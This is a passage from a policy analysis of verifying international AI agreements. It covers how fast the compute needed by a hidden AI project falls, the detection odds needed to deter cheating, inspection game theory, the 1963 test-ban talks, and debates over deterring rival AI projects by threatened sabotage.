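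If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a stream of new ideas comes from two old ones, whose benefits grow as companies add compute. A hidden project already has transformers and can't add much compute. The r that applies to it could therefore be close to 1 until someone finds another idea as good.

However, the study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Epoch AI points out that the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP and those on LSTMs used less than 10^17, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. The scales the study treats as small are also tiny for a covert project. At 10^16 FLOP, methods improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, more slowly than hardware did, but one H100e performs that many operations in 25 seconds. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, more than enough to benefit from methods that work best at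 scale.

To estimate how much hardware people needed to discover new methods, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in the Llama and DeepSeek models and added up the compute used in the original experiments. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Nine needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

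Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity rose about 2.1-fold. On those trends, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100e could do that much computation in three days, or about 130 times a year. Barnett counts only the experiments that researchers published, not the failures or the later tests at full scale. If including those raised the computation needed tenfold, the hidden cluster could still do enough for about 13 such innovations a year.

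The transformer shows how both studies can be right. Its inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. The design's full value appeared only when others built much larger versions. Finding an idea can take little compute even when recognizing a good one takes a lot, since small tests can mislead. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* says about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and largely discounts the chance that a small laboratory will discover a new approach that needs little compute. If the number comes from studies like that of Gundlach and colleagues, it measures how much compute a method saves at scale, not how large a laboratory must be to invent it.

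Some of the progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han trained small models using each year's published methods on each year's public data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. They suspect careful data selection matters less for large models, which can absorb a lot of poor text without harm. If so, progress from better data favors small projects. Data selection may also suit automated research, because agents can train models on different selections of text and see which works best. But the supply of text is limited, and Patel and Han did not test whether text written by AI models can replace it.

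Epoch AI also compares two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute. The recent gpt-oss-20b does far better on a general knowledge test than GPT-3, which implies an r between 2 and 5. This is the most relevant evidence for a cluster that can't grow, though the newer model may have learned partly from the output of larger models.

### Would the pace hold under an agreement?

Past rates of progress in methods come from a whole field, in which thousands of researchers read each other's work and compute budgets grew about fourfold a year. A hidden project would have a few dozen people, many AI agents and a fixed set of chips. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could slow progress in methods substantially. Barnett thinks such limits alone probably wouldn't slow it dramatically, partly because researchers short of compute would look for methods that need less.

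The AI Futures Project's example of a covert project in a world without chip factories assumes much slower progress than the historical rates. In it, the compute needed falls 10- to 100-fold in ten years, which is an r of only 1.26 to 1.58 per year. At those rates, it takes five to ten years to fall from 100,000 H100e to 10,000.

Automating AI research could make software progress much faster. Epoch AI's article puts the chance that AI systems doing all AI research would improve software 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%. If a covert project managed this, the compute it needed would fall below any detection threshold within months.

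The formula also assumes that the compute needed declines smoothly. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction attributes 72% of the progress over 11 years, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Another 352-fold jump would immediately cut a requirement of 100,000 H100e to fewer than 300. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden leaps that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, and that nobody has shown why Plan A would make them more likely. This supports giving such a jump a low probability in any one year, but that probability would accumulate over the many years an agreement would have to last.

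### When the frontier has moved on

The formula applies to a fixed capability, such as what the best AI systems could do in 2030. If the declared companies keep advancing and a hidden project reaches that level in 2036, it would be six years behind them in a race. It could still do harm if it could design pathogens or attack networks, although by then its rivals would have better AI systems for defense.

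If a hidden project is racing the declared companies, the hardware it needs may rise over time rather than fall. Forethought says total compute in Plan A grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Published methods help both sides equally, so a hidden project trying to keep a constant share of the world's compute would need 100 times as many chips in 2033 as in 2030. To keep up without adding chips, it would have to find secret methods that cut its needs by a factor of 4.6 every year, on top of any gains the declared companies made.

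The argument that the compute needed will fall below what can be detected early on is much stronger under a halt than under a managed slowdown, because under a halt an old capability can still put a project ahead.

### Ways to delay the crossing

One response is to limit the research. Scher and colleagues are worried about AI systems that automate AI research, and their draft agreement bans work on better methods. A covert project would then have nothing new to copy. But the ban would be hard to verify. About half of the innovations Barnett studied would have fit on eight H100s, and the draft lets anyone keep 16 without declaring them, so people could do banned research on hardware they are allowed to have. Barnett supports legal limits in addition to caps on compute. Koopmanschap and Barten say more work is needed to estimate how much a research ban would slow the fall in the compute needed.

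Plan A also limits algorithmic progress but lets companies add chips. According to a commenter who quotes a podcast, one of the plan's authors has agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators, because publishing all research would not be enough.

A critic doubts that they could. In his example, an Indian company publishes a paper on a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the AI also seems smarter, and that the paper leaves out too much for anyone to reproduce the work. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and European and American companies have copied the technique by the time it starts talks with India. The critic thinks such a system could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. If r would otherwise be 10, halving the pace reduces r to about 3.2, and the crossing comes after two years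 instead of one.

He is more confident in controls on chips, chip factories and the machines inside them, because these are physical objects. One contributor to *AI 2040* favors a version of the plan that lets methods improve but heavily restricts the supply of compute, and thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years. The AI Futures Project agrees that limiting compute would be easier to enforce than limiting algorithms. Limiting compute would also avoid building up hardware that could power a sudden race if the deal collapsed.

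Such controls keep new and more efficient chips away from hidden projects, but the projects can still use better methods on the chips they have already hidden. Those chips will eventually fail, though nobody knows how quickly. If four-fifths of them failed within five years, as the critic's understanding of chip lifetimes suggests, the hidden stock would shrink by about 28% a year. A project with an r of 1.26 would then lose effective compute, while one with an r of 1.58 would still gain about 15% a year. If the chips lasted long enough, both would gain.

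### How long compute might stay trackable

Speaking for himself and not for the AI Futures Project, Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* that the parties to an agreement should get what they want from it "before a few decades are up". Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, he argues, rivals who don't trust each other can't make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks measures that require little sacrifice could slow the trend toward that point, but stopping it might take authoritarian policies or slower economic growth.

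Alexander doesn't show a calculation, but we can check what his deadline implies. Suppose a dangerous AI takes a million H100e to train today, and a university can afford 100. The cost has to fall 10,000-fold before the university can train it. If that takes 20 to 30 years, better methods and cheaper chips together cut the cost by a factor of only 1.36 to 1.58 a year. Chips alone have been cutting it by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which leaves an r of between 1.03 and 1.2 for methods. His deadline of a few decades is therefore plausible only if the agreement nearly stops progress in methods, or slows progress in chips as well. If r stayed at 3 and chips kept improving, the university could afford to train the AI less than seven years from now.

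## How likely detection must be to deter a violation

A verifier can deter covert projects without being able to find every one. A government may decide not to start a project if it thinks the other parties would probably find it. The chance of detection needed to deter a government depends on what that government could gain and lose.

Call the gain from an undetected violation G, the loss after detection L, and the chance of detection p. G and L are both relative to what the state would have if it kept the agreement. On average, a violation is worth

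(1 − p)G − pL

Cheating therefore pays only if p is below

G ÷ (G + L)

If L equals G, the verifier needs a 50% chance of detection to deter the state. If L is nine times G, 10% is enough. If L is one ninth of G, the verifier needs 90%.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for monitoring data centers, uses a similar condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. It points out that a state that must stay hidden fails if the verifier catches it even once, so imperfect random checks can deter cheating.

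The condition becomes very demanding when the prize is large.

| Gain compared with loss | Chance of detection needed | Projects the verifier can afford to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 10% | 9 in 10 |
| Equal | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 9 times | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 99 times | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might put itself in one of the bottom rows. It might also expect to be too powerful to punish by the time anyone objected. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that agreements that only require states to declare large training runs appeal to states that expect any lead to be temporary, but that a leader that expects a permanent advantage has little reason to warn its rivals.

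But G is the value of trying, and a covert project may fail even if nobody finds it. Suppose the prize is worth 100 times L, but the project has only a 5% chance of winning it. G is then five times L, and the verifier needs an 83% chance of detection instead of 99%. Keeping hidden clusters small therefore helps deterrence, even if it makes them harder to find, as long as a small cluster is much less likely to succeed.

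### Detection before the project finishes

For deterrence, p is the chance that the verifier finds the project in time. If the chance of discovery in any one year is q, and the project takes T years, then

p = 1 − (1 − q)^T

If the verifier has a 20% chance of detecting a covert project each year, it has a 67% chance of finding a five-year project before it finishes, and a 96% chance of finding one that takes 14 years, like the covert project in Plan A. The next table shows the yearly chance needed to reach a given overall chance.

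| Overall chance needed | One-year project | Five-year project | 14-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 5% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 15% |

These rates assume that the other parties can stop the project on the day they find it. Harack and colleagues distinguish between when a state breaks a rule, when the verifier checks, and when the other parties respond, and each gap gives the violator time. If confirming a suspicion and agreeing on a response takes two years, the verifier has to find a five-year project within its first three years. With a 20% chance of detection each year, the verifier has only a 49% chance of finding it in time. Two years may be optimistic, since the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six.

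The constant yearly detection rate is also a simplification. Construction is easy to notice, so a verifier that fails to find a cluster in the first two years may be less likely to find it in each later year.

Late detection may be worthless because the result of an AI project is easy to copy. Inspectors can remove chips from a building, but they can't be sure that no copy of the model's weights has left it. The state also keeps whatever its researchers have learned. If it keeps a share k of its gain after detection, the chance needed rises to

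G ÷ ((1 − k)G + L)

If the loss from being caught (L) equals the gain from the violation (G), a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a state that would keep none of its gain once caught. The chance must be 67% if the state would keep half its gain, and 100% if it would keep all of it.

A late discovery can still be useful if the other parties can impose a heavy loss on the violator, or if it lets them prepare defenses against a model they otherwise wouldn't know about. It is least useful against a project that gains a decisive advantage.

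### Combining several methods

No single method is likely to reach the higher numbers in these tables, but several together might. Suppose satellites have a 30% chance of finding a project, chip records 40% and human sources 50%. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 79%. That is enough to deter a state whose gain is up to 3.8 times its loss.

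The detection methods are probably not independent, because a careful state would prepare to evade all of them. It might use chips smuggled in before the agreement, install them in an existing building on a military base, and staff the site from its security services. Satellite images would then show no construction, the chip accounts would omit the smuggled chips because nobody had recorded them, and few people would be able to report the site.

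Suppose 30% of possible projects are like this and no method can find them. For the methods to keep their average rates of 30%, 40% and 50% across all projects, they must have chances of about 43%, 57% and 71% of finding each of the rest. Together they find 93% of the rest, but only 65% of all projects. In the worst case, human sources would find every project that satellites or chip records would find, and the combined chance is 50%.

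| How the methods overlap | Combined chance | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 79% | 3.8 times the loss |
| The same 30% of projects escape all three | 65% | 1.9 times |
| Two methods add nothing to the best one | 50% | Equal to the loss |

Detection methods can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Digging a cluster into a mountain hides it from satellites but takes more workers, so human sources are most likely to succeed where satellites fail. If every method complemented the others in this way, the combined chance of detection could be above 79%. A verifier choosing which method to fund next should therefore care less about its average success rate than about whether it finds projects the others miss.

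The 79% figure also counts a success by any one method as detection, although a satellite image or a gap in the chip accounts usually produces only a suspicion. If inspectors can confirm 60% of correct suspicions, the chance of a confirmed discovery falls to 47%. Using more methods in parallel raises the chance of getting a lead, but the chance of proof falls with each further step needed to confirm it.

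### False alarms

Even a method that wrongly flags only 1% of innocent buildings will produce about 300 false suspicions if a verifier applies it to 30,000 candidate sites. If the country has one hidden cluster and the method has a 79% chance of flagging it, each suspicion has about a 1 in 380 chance of being correct.

At 18 inspections a year, the number that the United States and Russia allowed each other, checking all 300 sites would take almost 17 years. To finish in one year, inspectors would have to visit about six sites a week in a country that might object to each visit.

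A second test can shorten the list. If it also wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the 300 false suspicions fall to three. But if it recognizes 80% of real clusters, requiring it lowers the chance of finding the hidden one from 79% to 63%. The two tests may also wrongly flag many of the same sites, which would leave many more than three false suspicions. For example, a cold store that looks like a data center in a thermal image will probably look like one in electricity records too.

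False alarms give a violator an excuse. After 100 inspections that find only cold stores and telephone exchanges, a government can plausibly refuse the next one as harassment, and other countries may agree. The draft monitoring design describes the same problem inside declared data centers, where a mismatched record could mean cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. If the violator knows that it can blame a malfunction, the threat of detection deters it less, but the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. The design proposes a procedure that both sides accept in advance, in which disclosure increases in steps until they can attribute the anomaly to error or malice.

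An agreement could similarly make refusing an inspection a violation in itself. A guilty state could still refuse, but it would face consequences for doing so.

Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence more directly, because a state gains less from obeying the rules if the others may punish it anyway. If an innocent state has a chance f of suffering the loss L, the chance of detection needed becomes

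(G + fL) ÷ (G + L)

With L equal to G and f at 20%, the required chance of detection rises from 50% to 60%. With L at nine times G, it rises from 10% to 28%. Heavy penalties reduce the required chance of detection, but they also make it more important to accuse the right state.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the US government wanted to inspect the sites of some ambiguous events. The Soviet government offered three inspections a year. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the United States first asked for 10 to 12, then 10, and finally seven.

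Daley points out that each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not a figure from a technical expert. The Soviet side also had to consider that inspectors could spy. The American negotiators tied their number to the count of unidentified events. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko replied that the United States had already cut its own quota in half, which he said showed that the original quota had no foundation.

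Three and seven inspections both seem low if inspectors chose events at random. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* describes a proposed network of stations that would identify at least 90% of disturbances the size of a five-kiloton explosion. The rest could still lead to as many as 100 demands for inspections a year. If a state hid one test among 100 ambiguous events, three random inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it and seven would have a 7% chance. To deter the test, the loss from being caught would have to be about 32 times the gain from escaping detection with three inspections, or 13 times with seven.

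Ambiguous events on Soviet territory were probably much rarer than that by 1963, and inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious ones first. A weapons program also usually needs several tests.

| Ambiguous events in a year | Of which secret tests | Chance that three inspections find one | Chance that seven do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 20 | 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 20 | 4 | 51% | 85% |

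The difference between three and seven matters in the last row but hardly at all in the first. How much the negotiators' disagreement mattered therefore depended on the number of ambiguous events and the number of tests a cheater would need. They did not settle it, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

The IAEA has more explicit goals. For the most sensitive declared nuclear material, it has traditionally planned for at least a 90% chance of detecting that a significant quantity is missing, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. For less sensitive material, it has accepted chances as low as 20%. By the simple formula, a 90% chance of detection deters violations that would gain up to nine times the loss from being caught, and a 20% chance deters those that would gain up to a quarter of that loss.

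Those goals work because inspectors can return to a known facility and measure again. Searching 30,000 buildings for hidden clusters with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 1,500 false alarms. Nobody could also set a comparable goal for finding hidden clusters with much confidence, because a verifier can't count the clusters it misses.

### Inspection as a game

The chance of detection is not fixed, because both sides can change their behavior. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the American research institute RAND, analyzed test-ban inspections as a game. In the game, an inspector with a limited number of visits decides which ambiguous events to check, while a violator decides when to hide a test among them.

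In the simplest version, the inspector chooses whether to visit a single site, and a visit always reveals any violation. If the inspector always came, the state would comply and the visits would be wasted, but if the inspector then stopped coming, the state would cheat. Neither side can settle on one choice, so both have to choose unpredictably.

In the stable solution, the inspector visits with probability G/(G + L), which makes cheating and complying equally attractive to the state. The state cheats just often enough to make a visit worthwhile. If missing a violation is 50 times as bad for the inspector as making a visit, the state cheats 2% of the time.

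A heavier penalty therefore lets the inspector visit less often but doesn't reduce violations. If the other parties raise the penalty L from G to 9G, the inspector can visit 10% of the time instead of 50%. The state still cheats 2% of the time, because its rate depends only on the inspector's costs.

The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s that an inspector does better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If the inspector announces a rate slightly above G/(G + L) and is certain to keep to it, the state does best by complying. A treaty can help provide that certainty by requiring a minimum number of inspections each year, so that a government can't quietly stop funding them after several years without a violation.

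### "After Detection—What?"

So far L has been a number the verifier can take for granted. The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, thought it was the weakest part of the argument. In his RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters only a violator that fears consequences outweighing its gains. In January 1961 he published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*.

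Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reports that Iklé doubted world opinion would do much, because people forget quickly. He expected economic and political sanctions to be hard to sustain and to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also thought the injured country might put other policies ahead of responding to a violation it could no longer undo.

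That left military measures, of which Iklé distinguished two kinds. Restorative measures return the military balance to what it would have been without the agreement. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. He thought restorative measures would deter poorly, because the violator could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, L is then zero, so G/(G + L) is one however small the gain, and no chance of detection short of certainty is enough to deter.

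A response to a covert AI project could easily be restorative. If the other parties find 500,000 hidden chips and resume their own research, the violator is roughly where it would have been without an agreement, and may even be ahead because it started earlier. If it also has to give up the chips, it loses the $25 to $40 billion that such a cluster costs. That is a real loss, but small compared with a chance at dominance.

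Punishing a violator also hurts the countries that do it. Iklé wrote that countries would have to be visibly ready for a "double sacrifice" of higher military spending and the risk of a faster arms race. Under a halt on AI research, the equivalent would be for the other parties to restart dangerous work that they had agreed to stop because they feared it, so a violator might reasonably doubt that they would.

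One difficulty Roberts adds from the following 40 years is that a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq's. This might be less of a problem for an AI treaty if governments believed that superintelligence anywhere would threaten them all.

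The other difficulty is getting others to accept the evidence. Iklé wanted it to seem authoritative and impartial to the public, but in the 1980s the US government failed to convince many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons. A thermal image of a warm roof would be easy to dispute, and Roberts notes that allies may find disputing the evidence more convenient than helping to punish a violator.

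### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use AI to gain dominance or risk losing control of it. Since every state knows this, they argue, the threat of sabotage should deter such projects. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

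The response would escalate from spying to covert interference with training, then to open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and possibly to missile strikes. The last step would be attacks on assets unrelated to AI. To keep the escalation under control, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps clear in advance, build data centers far from cities, and accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only serves customers.

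Sabotage mainly removes the gain, so it resembles Iklé's restorative measures. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses essentially as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, so the state might as well try. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that sabotage would probably only delay the project, because developers can return to a saved version of the model and use other hardware. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian enrichment machines, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have affected. To deter a state that expects to dominate the world, the threat would have to extend to assets beyond the project, which makes a wider war more likely.

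Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined rival. It shows that the attacker is willing to go further, and it makes the rival spend money on protection instead of research. This would slow a race, but that is a weaker claim than saying the threat of sabotage prevents one.

The threat of sabotage also depends on knowing where the chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. That is true of a site like Colossus 2 but much less true of a cluster of 10,000 H100e. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list concealed and distributed data centers among the reasons that AI is less visible than a missile launch. A state can't sabotage a building it hasn't found, except through an insider or a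 network connection. The threat is therefore more credible against open projects than against the hidden ones that an agreement needs to deter.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat needs a line that the threatening state can monitor, and monitoring it requires the inspections. Threatening assets unrelated to AI would avoid the problem, but it would mean blackmailing a nuclear power over a suspicion.

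Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a large fleet of AI systems doing research with full autonomy. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. MIRI worries that it could go much faster, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Anthropic's estimate of the share of work that Claude leads rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year, and no single day in that period would have been an obvious time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can also deter. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. No rival has shut down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly how destructive an attack would have to be to trigger that response.

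AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) considers the harm that mistakes could do. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a new method that needs few chips. If each side fears that the other is about to attack, both have a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers exist but say the race itself creates them, with or without MAIM.

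*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of this debate, breaks the argument into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then use sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the whole argument holds, by which he means that the threat or use of sabotage delays AI development by at least six months. The multiplication is sound because the last two numbers are conditional on the steps before them, but each number is a personal judgment.

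The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a version of the same threat, since each side could destroy the other's declared data centers. One critic objects that radar can show whether someone has launched missiles, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts who often disagree. He also finds no procedure in the plan for settling a dispute between the first suspicion and the destruction of two economies' computers. A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better proposal, and thought that even the loose version was better than no agreement. The lack of such a procedure is especially serious for a hidden project, because nearly all evidence would start as a suspicion.

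### What leaders believe

The formula depends on three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that leaders know the chance of detection, that they care only about their own gains and losses, and that they expect the other parties to carry out their threats.

Deterrence depends on how likely leaders think detection is. A state that would be deterred by a 50% chance of detection will still cheat if its leaders think the chance is 30%, even if it is really 60%. Baker assumes that states would usually recognize a weak verification system, since experts examine such systems closely. But they may not recognize a strong one if part of it is secret. Western intelligence agencies watched Fordow for years before they exposed it, and an intelligence source can't deter a violator that doesn't know about it. A verifier has to decide how much to reveal about its methods, because revealing more strengthens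 deterrence but also makes the methods easier to evade.

MIRI notes that a risk-averse government might also pass up a gamble that is favorable on average, because it fears losing a huge investment or starting a war. The same uncertainty could instead push a frightened government to act before its rival does.

The formula's most serious omission is probably fear of the rival. It treats compliance as safe, but a state that complies may suffer a severe loss if its rival cheats. Suppose the rival has a chance r of cheating successfully, the state would then lose D, and an undetected project of its own would prevent that loss. The state's gain from cheating is then G + rD. If G equals L, r is 20% and D is ten times L, the gain is three times L, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 50% to 75%.

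Better verification therefore deters each state in two ways. It makes the state's own cheating more likely to fail, and it reduces r, the chance that the rival cheats successfully. Weak verification does the reverse, and Baker and Delaney both warn that states may then break an agreement mainly to avoid being second. Even a state that isn't aggressive may do this if it doubts that the verifier can see what the other side is doing.

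Finally, leaders may not believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could mistake a real Chinese threat for a bluff, and Delaney adds that many of China's past "final warnings" led to little. Suppose the other parties act on only a third of the violations they detect, and the state otherwise keeps its gain. If the loss is nine times the gain, the chance of detection needed to deter the state rises from 10% to 30%, which a verifier might manage. If the loss only equals the gain, it rises from 50% to 150%, so even finding every hidden cluster wouldn't deter the state.
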